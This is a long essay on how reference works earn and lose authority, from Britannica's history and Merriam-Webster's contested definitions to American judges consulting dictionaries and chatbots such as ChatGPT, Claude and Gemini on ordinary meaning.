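The printer Colin Macfarquhar and the engraver Andrew Bell published the first *Encyclopædia Britannica* in Edinburgh between 1768 and 1771. Their editor, William Smellie, liked to joke that he had made it with scissors, by clipping passages from other people's books. A later editor, George Gleig, presented *Britannica* as the respectable alternative to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. In 1801 he dedicated a supplement to George III, accused the *Encyclopédie* of spreading "the seeds of anarchy and atheism", and hoped his own volumes would counteract it.

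In the nineteenth century, Britannica's publishers turned to famous specialists. The economist David Ricardo and the novelist Walter Scott wrote for a supplement that began appearing in 1815. For the ninth edition (1875 to 1889), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote "Atom" and the biologist Thomas Huxley wrote on evolution. Contributors signed with their initials, and readers could look up who they were. People called the ninth edition the scholar's edition, and some of its articles were original research that few ordinary readers could have followed.

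The editors were willing to upset people. They gave the article "Bible" to William Robertson Smith, a young professor at a Free Church of Scotland college, who reported German scholars' view that Moses had not written Deuteronomy. His church tried him for heresy and removed him from his post in 1881, and he became joint editor of the encyclopedia the same year. Readers who believed that Moses wrote the book had reason to call Smith's article biased, but he could give his evidence, and most scholars eventually agreed with him.

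Marketing as well as scholarship put the Britannica in people's homes. In 1898 an American bookseller, Horace Hooper, arranged for the London *Times* to sell reprints of the ninth edition under the newspaper's name, at a large discount and payable in installments. Hooper later became the Britannica's owner, and he obtained the imprint of Cambridge University Press for the eleventh edition (1910 to 1911). About 1,500 contributors wrote its 29 volumes under the editor Hugh Chisholm, in a more readable style than that of the ninth. Hooper advertised it as the sum of human knowledge.

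From the 1930s the company relied on door-to-door salespeople, who persuaded parents that a set would help their children at school. Some were dishonest about why they had called. In 1976 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered the company to have its representatives show a card at the door saying they had come to sell encyclopedias. A family that had paid so much for a set had a motive to trust it.

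### What readers took on trust

The eleventh edition of the Britannica is still famous for the quality of its writing, and that reputation could lend credibility to unsupported claims, such as those in its article "Negro". Thomas Athol Joyce, an ethnographer at the British Museum, wrote the general part, which stated that "mentally the negro is inferior to the white". He claimed that Black children were intelligent but that their development slowed or reversed as they grew up. He admitted that there was little evidence for the theory that the bones of the skull closed too early. He then wrote that most of the supposed decline was "no doubt" due to an interest in sex after puberty, but gave no evidence for this either.

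Joyce's claims were false, and scholars had already challenged such claims when he wrote. The anthropologist Franz Boas had been arguing since 1894 that differences in achievement between peoples did not show differences in ability, and he published a book making this case in 1911. Joyce could have attributed his opinion to himself and those who shared it, and set out Boas's objections. Instead he wrote in the same confident tone that other contributors used for chemistry or the dates of kings. Readers who had found Britannica reliable on those subjects had no warning that this article was less reliable. Readers could also see from his initials that an expert had written it, which probably made them more likely to believe it.

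On Catholic subjects, the editors' choice of author often mattered more than any single statement. For the ninth edition's article on the Jesuits, they chose Richard Littledale, an Anglican clergyman best known for *Plain Reasons against Joining the Church of Rome*. The eleventh edition reused his article, with revisions by Ethelred Taunton, a Catholic priest who was also a critic of the order. Chisholm gave "Anarchism" to Peter Kropotkin, himself a famous anarchist. Either policy is defensible, since an opponent may notice faults that a member would hide, and a member usually knows more. But a reader who looked up only one of these articles could not have known that the editors chose an adherent for anarchism and critics for the Jesuits.

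The eleventh edition was not uniformly hostile to Catholics. Cuthbert Butler, a Benedictine abbot, wrote much of its material on monks and friars. This makes it hard to accuse Chisholm of deliberate hostility, but most of the people who decided which Catholic subjects needed a Catholic author were not Catholic.

### Rivals and critics

Some American Catholics had already decided to produce their own encyclopedia. John Wynne, a Jesuit who had complained publicly about errors in existing ones, joined four other editors in New York in 1905. They published the fifteen volumes of the *Catholic Encyclopedia* between 1907 and 1912, with the formal approval of the archbishop of New York. In their preface they accepted that there was "no specifically Catholic science", but wanted to record what Catholics had contributed to science and to set out Catholic doctrine with authority. A Jesuit, John Hungerford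 Pollen, wrote the article on the Jesuits.

The work was partisan, but readers could see that from the title. It was also franker than a hostile reader might expect. John Gerard, another Jesuit, wrote in its article on Galileo that the church authorities had made "a grave and deplorable error". A reader of both Littledale and Pollen on the Jesuits would probably have learned more than a reader of either alone. But few households could afford two encyclopedias, and a Protestant family had little reason to buy this one.

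Producing a rival work also takes money and organization. W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black American sociologist, began planning an *Encyclopedia Africana* in 1909, while Chisholm's contributors were still at work. He wrote to scholars around the world but could not raise the funds. He tried again in the 1930s and in Ghana in the 1960s, but died in 1963 with the work unfinished. The people Joyce had insulted had far fewer bishops and colleges of their own, and a much smaller market, than Catholics did, so Britannica's readers went without an equivalent reply.

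The American critic Willard Huntington Wright attacked Britannica on different grounds in *Misinforming a Nation* (1917). He argued that it was the work of provincial, middle-class Englishmen, and that Americans who trusted it were letting England colonize their minds. He compared the space and praise it gave British figures with what it gave everyone else in novels, plays, painting, music, science and philosophy. His last chapter listed two hundred people he thought the editors should have included.

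Counting space was a sensible method because this kind of slant does not show up in any one entry. An article on a minor English novelist may be accurate in every line and still be three times too long. But Wright needed an independent measure of how much space each person deserved, and he mostly used his own taste, which favored modern painters and German philosophers. None of his chapters dealt with race. The publisher seems to have made no detailed reply, and American families kept buying the set.

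The company did respond to Catholics, and by the fourteenth edition of 1929 it had allowed some of them to revise entries they disliked. Joseph McCabe, a former priest turned atheist, complained in *The Lies and Fallacies of the Encyclopædia Britannica* (1947) that facts unwelcome to the church had disappeared. He quoted a Catholic federation in London that had taken credit for the changes. The revisers may well have corrected some errors, but an organized group had negotiated over the text in private, and readers of the new version couldn't see what it had replaced.

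Harvey Einbinder, a physicist, made the most damaging case against the Britannica's accuracy in *The Myth of the Britannica* (1964). He spent several years comparing recent printings with earlier editions and with modern scholarship. He listed more than 600 substantial articles that the editors had carried over from much older editions, some from the nineteenth century, while the company sold the set as up to date. Some articles still presented old legends as fact, such as the story that Galileo dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

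The company defended its policy of continuous revision, under which editors updated part of the work at each annual printing instead of preparing a new edition. A few hundred outdated articles were also a small share of tens of thousands. That is a fair point about the overall error rate, but it does not answer Einbinder's main complaint, which was that a buyer could not tell a revised article from one written decades earlier. In 1974 the company published a reorganized fifteenth edition. Its editors had been planning a new edition for years, so Einbinder deserves only part of the credit.

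### Bias, error or price

None of these critics visibly hurt sales. In 1990, 26 years after Einbinder's book, the company sold more sets in the United States than ever before. Sales there then fell by more than half in four years.

| Period | Sets sold |
|---|---|
| 1990, United States | about 120,000 |
| 1994, United States | about 51,000 |
| 2010 printing, up to March 2012 | about 8,000 |

The main cause was the CD-ROM. In 1993 Microsoft released Encarta, a multimedia encyclopedia that soon sold for about $99 and often came free with a new computer. Most of its text came from Funk & Wagnalls, which Americans bought one volume at a time in supermarkets. Hardly anyone thought Encarta was as good as Britannica, which cost around $1,500 in print. But parents who wanted to help their children at school could now buy a computer instead and get an encyclopedia with it.

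Britannica had the technology to compete, since a subsidiary had released a multimedia encyclopedia in 1989, but its sales force was an obstacle. A salesperson earned several hundred dollars on each printed set, a commission that a $99 disc could not cover. When the company put Britannica itself on CD-ROM in 1994, it charged around $1,000 to people who had not bought the books. In January 1996 the owners sold the company to investors led by the Swiss financier Jacob Safra for about $135 million, and the new management soon ended door-to-door sales in the United States. Most of the damage was done before Wikipedia launched in 2001. In March 2012 the company announced that it would stop printing sets, which by then brought in less than 1% of its revenue.

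Price and convenience therefore explain Britannica's fall far better than bias or error. The edition with the worst article on race was also the most admired, and the errors Einbinder found did not stop the company from having its best year a generation later. Sales are an imperfect measure of authority. Catholics who stopped trusting Britannica on the Jesuits may still have bought it for everything else, and many people who bought Encarta would have believed Britannica if the two had disagreed. But people who no longer open an encyclopedia cannot use it to settle their arguments, even if they still respect it.

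Millions of people kept consulting Britannica on the web. In a complaint against the AI search company Perplexity, Britannica (2025) reported more than a billion sessions on its main site in 2024 and another 1.4 billion on its other sites, including its subsidiary Merriam-Webster's. Subscriptions and advertising on those sites helped pay for the editors.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

In March 2026 Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in federal court in New York. They accused it of copying nearly 100,000 online articles to train its models (Courthouse News, *Reference giants launch copyright fight against OpenAI*). They also complained that ChatGPT reduced visits to their sites by giving users near-verbatim copies or summaries of their work. The publishers had approached OpenAI about a license in November 2024 and alleged that it turned them down.

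In one of the publishers' examples, ChatGPT was asked for Merriam-Webster's definition of "plagiarize" and allegedly replied with the dictionary's exact wording. *The dictionaries are suing OpenAI for 'massive' copyright infringement* (Angelo, 2026) also described the publishers' prediction of "a downward spiral", in which lost revenue leads to poorer content, which leads to further losses. OpenAI replied that it trained its models on publicly available data and that the practice was protected by fair use, the American rule allowing some copying without permission.

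The publishers also claimed under trademark law that ChatGPT had harmed their reputation. They alleged that it sometimes invented text and credited it to them, and sometimes left out parts of their articles without telling the user. In passages quoted in Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II*, they argued that their names led users to believe such answers were "factually correct, complete, and authoritative", and that this weakened or tarnished their trademarks. The publishers have a commercial interest in describing their names as a mark of truth, but the harm they allege is plausible. Someone who discovers that an invented definition under Merriam-Webster's name is wrong will blame the dictionary, and its editors may never find out.

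No court has ruled on any of this. On April 21, 2026, Judge Sidney Stein approved the two sides' agreement to pause the case until he decides whether he can resolve the older copyright cases against OpenAI without a trial (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits*, 2026). Those cases include suits by the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals in November (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). By November 24, the two sides in the Guild's case had filed their final arguments and were waiting for a hearing date (The Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026). If Stein rules that training on copyrighted work is fair use, Britannica will lose much of its copyright case, but it could still pursue the claim that ChatGPT puts Britannica's name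 on things its editors never wrote.

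## Merriam-Webster and the definitions of marriage, racism and female

Merriam-Webster, Britannica's partner in the lawsuit against OpenAI, revises its entries all the time, and hardly anyone notices. But since the 1990s, a few revisions have led to petitions, boycott threats and, in one case, death threats.

The critics in these disputes made three different complaints, often in the same letter. They said that an entry misreported how people use a word, that even an accurate entry gave a usage the dictionary's approval, or that the editors had changed an entry because of politics. Evidence of usage can settle only the complaint about accuracy. The charge of politics depends on when and why the editors acted, and an entry they changed under pressure may still be accurate.

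### How editors change an entry

According to a Merriam-Webster help page, most of the company's editors spend an hour or two a day reading books, newspapers and magazines and marking interesting uses of words. Each marked passage becomes a citation, which records the word, its context and its source. The company has nearly 17 million citations. Editors look for use that is frequent over time, widespread across regions or industries, and meaningful, according to Merriam-Webster's *How a Word Gets Into the Dictionary*. The "longest word in the dictionary" fails the last test because people mention it only as an example of a long word.

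In her lecture *The Dictionary, the Definer, and How the Internet Has Changed Them Both*, Brewster (2021) explained how she had defined "side-eye" as a senior editor at Merriam-Webster. She read 29 citations, including one from a 1916 Arizona newspaper, and then searched several databases. Her definition put the word in a category, "glance or gaze", and specified that the look is sidelong and often scornful. Brewster called the criteria for entering a word "intentionally vague". The noun "side-eye" dates from 1797 but did not qualify until 2016, while the editors entered "Covid-19" 34 days after it was coined.

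She also said that the editors rely especially on published, edited text. A use that journalists and academics adopt early will therefore tend to qualify for the dictionary sooner than one found mostly in speech.

When an established word gains a new use, the editor can widen an existing sense or write a separate one. Merriam-Webster used to list the oldest sense first and is now moving to the most common first, according to its *How to Use the Dictionary*. The editor may also add a usage label such as "offensive", which covers words likely to offend even when the speaker doesn't mean them to. Senior colleagues review the draft. Johnson printed much of his evidence under each word, but Merriam-Webster's citation file is private, so outsiders can't check most of these decisions.

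### A racial slur

In 1997 Delphine Abraham, a Black computer technician in Ypsilanti, Michigan, looked up the most notorious English slur for Black people in *Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary*. The first definition was "a black person", followed by a note that people usually took the word to be offensive. In a paragraph below, partly reprinted in The Charlotte Post (1997), the dictionary described it as perhaps the most offensive racial slur in English. Abraham started an email petition, and the civil rights organization NAACP threatened a boycott. Merriam-Webster replied that it found the slur abhorrent but had a duty to report that people used it.

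In 1998, after consulting a panel of staff and outsiders, Merriam-Webster agreed to revise its treatment of about 200 offensive words but refused to remove them, JTA reported. The main change was to move the warning from after the definition to before it. Kweisi Mfume, the NAACP's president, was not satisfied. "We believe it is a racial slur, not a noun," he said. The Washington Examiner's *IMPROPER NOUNS* (1998) quoted his remark to mock it.

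Mfume was wrong about the grammar, since a slur can be a noun, but he had a good point about accuracy. Readers can normally put a definition in place of the word it defines. If they replace this word with "a black person", the sentence loses its contempt, which is most of what the speaker meant to convey. Oxford's American editors avoided the problem by describing the word rather than the people. Abate (2003), in *NAACP WINS*, a message to a mailing list for linguists, quoted their definition, "a contemptuous term for a black or dark-skinned person". Merriam-Webster's editors already did something similar for words such as "Kleenex", stating what people use the word for instead of defining it.

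The evidence for the other complaints is mixed. A reader who saw the label and the paragraph could hardly have thought that the editors approved of the slur. The boycott threat did prompt the revision, but the revision made the entry slightly more accurate. Editors had also applied such labels inconsistently when nobody was campaigning. They marked "redskin" as "often contemptuous" in the first *Collegiate* of 1898 and dropped the label in 1910. When Mother Jones asked about the change for *"Often Contemptuous" and "Usually Offensive"* (2013), the company could not explain it.

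*Dictionary Boycotts and the Power of Popular (Re)Definition* (2021) concludes that such campaigns have often won limited changes, and recommends that dictionary makers treat public protests as mandates to work more ethically. That would be hard with "marriage", because the protesters wanted opposite things.

### Marriage

Until 2003 the *Collegiate* defined marriage only as a union with someone "of the opposite sex". That year's edition kept this sense and added a second below it, for a union with someone of the same sex "in a relationship like that of a traditional marriage". Kory Stamper, then one of the editors, wrote in an essay for Literary Hub that they had hundreds of citations for the newer use, from opponents of same-sex marriage as well as supporters. They chose a separate sense partly because writers so often put "gay" or "same-sex" in front of the word, which suggested that most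 people still saw two kinds of marriage. If writers had commonly used plain "marriage" for any couple, the editors would have taken it as a sign that the two senses were merging.

At first the company received more complaints about the slang word "phat" than about its definition of marriage. Then in March 2009 WorldNetDaily, a conservative news site, accused it of resolving the national argument over marriage "by simply writing a new definition", according to Fox News. Stamper soon received more than 500 emails, many abusive, and the comedian Stephen Colbert joked that he might have been gay-married for six years without knowing it. The company replied to the criticism that the definition was "neither news nor unusual", according to ABA Journal's *Webster Makes It Official*.

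The editors had reported usage accurately, since even opponents of "same-sex marriage" were using the word in the new sense. The charge that they were politically motivated is also weak, because *The American Heritage Dictionary* and the *Oxford English Dictionary* had both covered the use by 2000, and Merriam-Webster added it years before the campaign, with no publicity.

Most of the letter writers objected because they took the entry as approval of same-sex marriage. Jim Daly, president of the Christian group Focus on the Family, wrote that the company could be "shaping culture". Merriam-Webster's standard reply is that defining a word doesn't mean approving of it. But Stamper admits that dictionary companies taught the public to think otherwise, and Merriam-Webster used the slogan "The Voice of Authority" well into the 1990s. Nobody seems to have measured whether the entry changed anyone's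 opinion of same-sex marriage.

By 2009 supporters of same-sex marriage had a better complaint about accuracy. Massachusetts had allowed it since 2004, so some couples were legally married while the dictionary described their relationship as "like" a marriage. Stamper writes that from about 2012, as many people complained about the entry still having two senses as about the same-sex sense itself. Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that the editors replaced both in 2017 with a single sense, in which people are "united as spouses". The Supreme Court had made same-sex marriage legal nationwide two years earlier, so the editors followed events rather slowly.

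### Racism

In late May 2020 Kennedy Mitchum, a recent graduate of Drake University in Iowa, wrote to Merriam-Webster about its definition of "racism", which people she argued with kept pasting in to argue that racism required believing one's own race superior. She wanted the entry to cover prejudice combined with social and institutional power. The editors agreed to revise it, though the old wording was still online in August.

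| Sense | Old entry | Revised entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The belief that race largely determines people's traits and makes one race superior | That belief, plus behavior and attitudes that reflect it, including discrimination and prejudice |
| 2 | A political program or system based on racism | The systemic oppression of one racial group to another's advantage, or a system based on racism |
| 3 | Racial prejudice or discrimination | No separate sense |

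Two of the company's editors gave conflicting explanations. Peter Sokolowski, its editor at large, said that the second sense already covered what Mitchum wanted and that the editors were only making the wording clearer. Alex Chambers, the editor who answered her, wrote that leaving out the systemic side of racism itself promoted a viewpoint. He apologized for "the harm and offense we have caused", according to Paper's *Merriam-Webster Broadens Definition of Racism*.

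Chambers was closer to the truth about the old entry, which described a system "founded on racism" and so relied on the first sense, racism as a belief. But since the 1960s many writers have used "institutional racism" for arrangements that put a racial group at a disadvantage even if nobody running them believes in racial superiority, so Mitchum was right that the entry was incomplete. The editors did not make her meaning the only one. A rumor spread that under the new definition only white people could be racist, but Sokolowski told Snopes that this was "entirely untrue".

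New Discourses' *Redefining "Racism"*, an essay against what it called activist lexicography, asked why the entry needed revising if the second sense already covered Mitchum's meaning, a question Sokolowski's account invited. The charge that the revision was political also has some support. Merriam-Webster's *I would like to see a particular word added to or deleted* says that lobbying does not get words in or out of the dictionary. That policy concerns whole words rather than definitions, but Chambers's email still fits it badly, since he told Mitchum that the revision "would not have been made without your persistence". Writers had used the systemic sense for decades, so new citations can't explain why the editors acted in June 2020. Mitchum's letters and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd probably explain the timing.

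### Sexual preference

On October 13, 2020, Judge Amy Coney Barrett used the phrase "sexual preference" at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, told her that it was "an offensive, an outdated term" because it implied that sexual orientation was a choice. The same day, Merriam-Webster labeled "preference" in this sense offensive and added a note giving the same reason. The entry had no such warning as late as September 28, according to The Week's *Merriam-Webster updates definition of ‘sexual preference’ after Judge Barrett uses term* (2020).

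The Federalist (2020), a conservative magazine, accused Merriam-Webster of changing its entry for "preference" to match the Democrats' argument. Sokolowski replied that the editors had already planned the change and released it early because so many people were looking up the word. Gigafact's *Did Merriam-Webster recently update its definition of ‘preference’?* (2020) also quotes him as saying that all revisions "reflect evidence of use".

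The label was defensible as a report of usage. GLAAD, a gay rights group that advises journalists on language, had for years warned journalists against the phrase. But plenty of people used it without meaning or noticing any offense, including Joe Biden earlier in 2020, and the note did not mention them. The hearing determined when the label was added, even by the company's own account, and the company published no dated draft that would show whether the editors had decided on it beforehand. Many of the people looking up the phrase that day wanted to know whether Hirono was right, and they found an entry that the editors had just changed in her favor. The editors could easily have waited a few weeks, and a temporary note that a revision was under way would have been more open.

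### Female and woman

By October 2021 Merriam-Webster's entry for "female" included a sense for people whose gender identity is "the opposite of male", as well as the older one for the sex that can typically bear young or produce eggs. Jeremy Hanson posted a comment on the entry saying that gender identity did not exist and that whoever wrote the entry "should be hunted down and shot". He also threatened to bomb the company's headquarters. Merriam-Webster closed its offices in Springfield and New York, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced for Threatening Merriam-Webster with Anti-LGBTQ Violence*. Police arrested Hanson in April 2022, and he pleaded guilty that September. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

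Many peaceful critics share Hanson's view that gender identity doesn't exist. Someone who holds that view can still accept that people use "female" this way, just as an atheist can accept an entry for "angel". Critics can reply that lexicographers call a unicorn a "mythical" animal, and so sometimes tell readers that a thing isn't real. But gender identity usually means a person's own sense of being male, female or neither, and people do report having one. The definition's wording is easier to criticize, because a reader learns almost nothing from "the opposite of male" about what such an identity involves.

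Cambridge's editors faced the same question with "woman". In 2022 they kept "an adult female human being" as the first sense and added another for an adult who lives and identifies as female, whatever sex they were assigned at birth. They changed "man" to match. They said they had studied how people used the words and that learners of English should know the newer meaning. As with the same-sex sense of "marriage" in 2003, the old definition stayed intact and critics noticed the addition only later. The case that Cambridge misreported usage is also weak, because people on both sides of the argument over trans women know the newer use well.

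In 2020 Oxford University Press revised its entry for "woman" after about 30,000 people signed a petition that Maria Beatrice Giovanardi had started in 2019. The signers objected to synonyms such as "bitch" and to examples that showed women as sex objects or as men's subordinates. Oxford labeled the insulting synonyms more clearly and changed a sense about "a man's" wife or girlfriend to "a person's". It kept the insults because people use them. The old examples could give a false picture of how people usually use the word, even though real writers may have produced every one of them. The petition was therefore partly a complaint about accuracy, but the editors dealt with it when they did because of public pressure, as with Mitchum's letters.

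### What numbered senses can and cannot do

Numbered senses let an editor report rival uses of a word without calling either a mistake. Suppose two people disagree about whether a bank's lending rules are racist. One points out that nobody at the bank thinks any race is inferior, and the other points out that the rules shut out most Black applicants. From the revised entry, they can see that they are using two established senses of the word, which may be enough to end a simple misunderstanding.

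Editors can make definitions more useful by adding notes on who uses each sense and where. Brewster describes a long note on "sex" and "gender" that the editors wrote partly in answer to complaints. According to the note, technical and medical writers tend to use "sex" for biology and "gender" for psychological and social traits, while journalists and the general public often don't make that distinction. Print editors seldom had room for that much detail.

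But readers tend to read the numbering of senses as a ranking. On Merriam-Webster's *Word Matters Podcast*, the editor Ammon Shea said that people constantly took the first sense for the most correct one, though for most of the company's history it was the oldest. Putting the most widely used sense first makes the numbering more informative, but that sense isn't necessarily the best one for a particular purpose.

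The numbering of senses also doesn't show how common each one is. The Pluralism Project's *Dictionary Criticized for Definition of Anti-Semitism* (2004) reported that the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee had protested that year because Webster's Third still listed "opposition to Zionism" as a second sense of "anti-Semitism". That sense had been there for more than forty years, alongside the ordinary one, hostility toward Jews. A reader could not tell from the entry whether it was standard or rare, and anyone who wanted to call a critic of Israel an anti-Semite could cite it.

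Even the number of senses a dictionary gives a word can be part of a dispute. Listing one sense of "marriage" or two implied that there were one or two kinds of marriage, which was close to what the public was arguing about. Stamper's test of counting modifiers such as "gay" is a reasonable way to decide what most writers think, but it can't show whether they are right.

A dictionary entry also doesn't settle which sense people should use in a law or an argument. As in the argument over Orbán, the two people discussing the bank may accept both definitions and still disagree about which should count. Merriam-Webster's editors acknowledge this limit in a note at "racism", where they warn that quoting a dictionary is unlikely to persuade the other person. When the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 referred to biological sex, it relied on how the Act's provisions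 worked together and said it was not deciding what the word meant elsewhere.

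## Dictionaries and language models in American courts

The UK Supreme Court's approach to "woman" was typical of British judges, who seldom cite dictionaries. Visual Thesaurus quotes a count that found specific dictionary definitions in only seventeen of that court's decisions over seven years. The U.S. Supreme Court, which hears a similar number of cases, cited definitions in 225 opinions in the first ten years of this century. In the United States, a dictionary editor's wording can therefore affect how much tax an importer pays or how long someone spends in prison.

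American judges usually start from a text's ordinary meaning, which *Googling for Meaning* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2016) describes as what an ordinary English speaker would understand from it. One reason is fairness, since people have to obey laws they didn't write and can only go by what the words appear to mean. Ordinary meaning matters most to textualists, who think a law's words bind a court whatever lawmakers hoped to achieve. Purposivists give more weight to a law's aims but cite dictionaries just as often.

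A dictionary gives judges evidence from outside the case. Its editors usually wrote the entry before the dispute began and have no stake in who wins. Lawyers on both sides can look up the entry, but they would have nothing to check if the judge relied only on personal intuition about the word.

### Tomatoes, phone rates, guns and interpreters

In 1886 customs officials charged John Nix, a New York produce merchant, a 10% duty on tomatoes from the West Indies. The tariff law taxed vegetables but not fruit, so he sued to get his money back. His lawyer read definitions to the court from Webster's, Worcester's and the Imperial dictionaries. The other side replied with the entries for pea, eggplant, cucumber, squash and pepper, which botanists also count as fruits.

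The Supreme Court ruled against Nix in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). Justice Horace Gray wrote that tomatoes were vegetables "in the common language of the people", who ate them with dinner and not as dessert. The justices got the ordinary meaning from their own experience of meals and accepted dictionaries only as aids to the court's "memory and understanding", not as evidence.

A century later the Court relied on dictionaries much more heavily. The Communications Act of 1934 required telephone companies to file their rates with the Federal Communications Commission but let the agency "modify" the requirement. The agency excused every long-distance company except AT&T. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Court ruled that this went too far because nearly every dictionary that Justice Antonin Scalia knew of defined "modify" as making a moderate or minor change.

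The agency's side cited Webster's Third, which included the sense "to make a basic or important change in". Scalia set that sense aside, noting that Webster's Third came out 27 years after the Act and also listed the opposite sense. He added that critics, including Follett and Macdonald, had attacked the dictionary for presenting common errors as proper usage.

The date was a good reason to discount the entry, but the dictionary's descriptive policy was not. Scalia wanted to know how people used "modify", and a dictionary that records common usage, including errors, is better evidence of that than one whose editors leave out usage they dislike. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, warned that dictionaries were no substitute for studying how a word works in a particular law.

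Judges can also read too much into the order of a dictionary's senses. Frank Muscarello drove to a marijuana sale with a handgun locked in his truck's glove compartment. Federal law added five years in prison for anyone who "uses or carries" a gun during a drug trafficking crime. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), five justices held that he had carried it. Justice Stephen Breyer relied partly on the first sense of "carry" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which covers moving things by vehicle. But that dictionary lists the oldest sense first, so the order doesn't show which sense is most common now.

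Breyer also searched newspaper databases for sentences that mentioned carrying, weapons and vehicles. He estimated that perhaps more than a third of them referred to guns in a car. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, wondered what "carry" meant in the other two-thirds. She preferred a definition from *Black's Law Dictionary*, under which a person carries a weapon on the body or in clothing, ready for use. English speakers plainly use the word both ways. Ginsburg argued that the Court should have chosen the narrower sense, because courts are supposed to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

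The justices used dictionaries more carefully in *Taniguchi v. Kan Pacific Saipan* (2012). A Japanese baseball player had sued a resort after falling through a deck, and lost. The resort wanted him to pay for translating documents, under a law that let winners recover the cost of "interpreters". Justice Samuel Alito found that most dictionaries defined an interpreter as someone who translates speech, though a few had a sense broad enough to cover documents. He wrote that such a definition "does not establish that the word is ordinarily understood in that sense". Alito considered how common the broader sense was as well as whether it existed. Counting dictionaries is a rough way to judge that, but it is better than relying on the first one that supports a preferred reading.

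### Why critics call the practice selective

The Supreme Court cited dictionaries about five times a term between 1958 and 1983, according to Kevin Werbach. By the 1992 term, definitions appeared in 28% of its 107 cases with published opinions. *Chief Justice Webster* (2020) put the share at half of all decisions in the 2018 term.

*Oasis or Mirage* (Brudney and Baum, 2013) is the most comprehensive study of how Supreme Court justices use dictionaries. Brudney and Baum examined nearly 700 employment, business and criminal law cases from 1986 to 2011. They called the practice "strikingly ad hoc" and concluded that dictionaries gave the Court's opinions only the appearance of authority.

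In a later essay, Brudney and Baum looked at the opinions federal appeals judges had written before those same cases reached the Supreme Court. The appeals judges cited dictionaries much less often than the justices did, so they had often decided the same questions without citing one. But the justices mostly take cases that have divided lower courts and may need to look harder at a word, so the gap doesn't prove that they used definitions only for show.

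The Court has also not explained how it chooses dictionaries. Samuel Thumma and Jeffrey Kirchmeier began tracking its use of dictionaries in the 1990s. Their follow-up study, *Scaling the Lexicon Fortress* (Kirchmeier and Thumma 2010), reported that the Court had issued no definitive ruling on the proper use of dictionaries. *Measuring the Fortress* points out that dictionaries often differ in important ways, so a judge who cites one may unknowingly take sides in a dispute among lexicographers.

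Few of these critics want judges to give up dictionaries. Most ask for more consistent use, or would limit them to technical, unfamiliar or foreign words, according to an article from Duquesne University. That is sensible, because a judge who wants a particular result can pick among speeches in Congress as easily as among definitions. When the majority relies on a published definition, a dissenter can at least show that the choice was a bad one, as Ginsburg tried to do in *Muscarello*.

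### A judge asks ChatGPT

James Snell, a contractor in Alabama, installed a trampoline at ground level in a client's yard, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. After a child was hurt on it, he asked his insurer to cover him under a policy for landscaping work. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled against him because he had said in his application that he did no work on recreational equipment, so it didn't need to decide what "landscaping" meant.

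Judge Kevin Newsom, a textualist, had already spent hours on that question, as he described in a separate opinion in *Snell*. The dictionaries didn't make clear whether landscaping had to involve plants or make a yard look better. He had once regraded his own yard without improving its appearance, and thought of that as landscaping. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. It gave a broad definition that covered changes for "aesthetic or practical purposes". When the clerk asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, its answer was yes.

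Google's Bard, since replaced by Gemini, gave a less definite answer. Its reply was that a trampoline counted as landscaping under a broad definition but not under a narrow one, and that there was "no right or wrong answer". Newsom printed this reply in an appendix. In the opinion itself he wrote that both models indicated that Snell's work "just might be landscaping", a summary that was fair to Bard only because it included the word "might".

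Newsom argued mainly that language models learn from a huge range of writing, from novels to comment threads, and so should be good at predicting how ordinary people use words. They are also much cheaper than surveys. He admitted that they invent facts, may underrepresent people who write little online, and could tempt lawyers to keep rewording a question until they liked the answer. But he argued that dictionaries have similar weaknesses, and that judges rarely explain how they choose a definition, whereas he had published his questions and the answers.

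Newsom, whose court serves three Southern states, also gave an example in which the dictionary did better. ChatGPT defined "toboggan" only as a sled, while *Merriam-Webster's Collegiate* also listed a knitted cap and labeled that sense chiefly Southern and Midland.

Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". Both models' definitions contained the phrase "the visible features of an area of land", so the models may well have been repeating a reference work rather than summarizing how millions of people use the word. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) suspect that models often draw more on what people write about language than on how they use it.

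On reflection, Newsom decided he should have asked only for the general meaning of "landscaping", as he would with a dictionary, and not whether it covered a trampoline. The judge would then apply the word to the facts. But the general question had not settled much, since he could have got an equally broad definition from the dictionaries he started with.

### Thirty answers about restraint

In September 2024 the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided *United States v. Deleon*, in which a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier but had not touched him. Federal sentencing guidelines recommended a longer sentence if anyone "was physically restrained". Earlier decisions required the judges to apply that provision, although Newsom and his colleague Robin Rosenbaum thought those decisions were wrong.

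Rosenbaum looked up "restrain" and "physically" separately and combined the definitions. She concluded that the restraint had to involve the body and could not be purely psychological. Newsom agreed, but observed that he knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. Combining definitions also fails for phrases such as "white noise", which has nothing to do with color. Newsom thought language models could help in such cases because they learn from phrases in context.

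When Newsom put the same question to Claude twice, he got slightly different answers, which worried him. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each, using a new chat every time. The replies, reproduced in an appendix to *Deleon*, varied in length, structure and examples. ChatGPT and Claude referred to physical force, means or barriers in every reply, and Gemini usually gave examples such as holding, tying and locking. Newsom found a "common core" in the replies, that restraint required tangible force through either bodily contact or an object.

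He explained that the variation arose because chatbots normally select their words partly at random, which makes them more useful for tasks such as brainstorming. He came to see the variation as a strength, because people would also define the phrase in slightly different ways if a pollster stopped them in the street.

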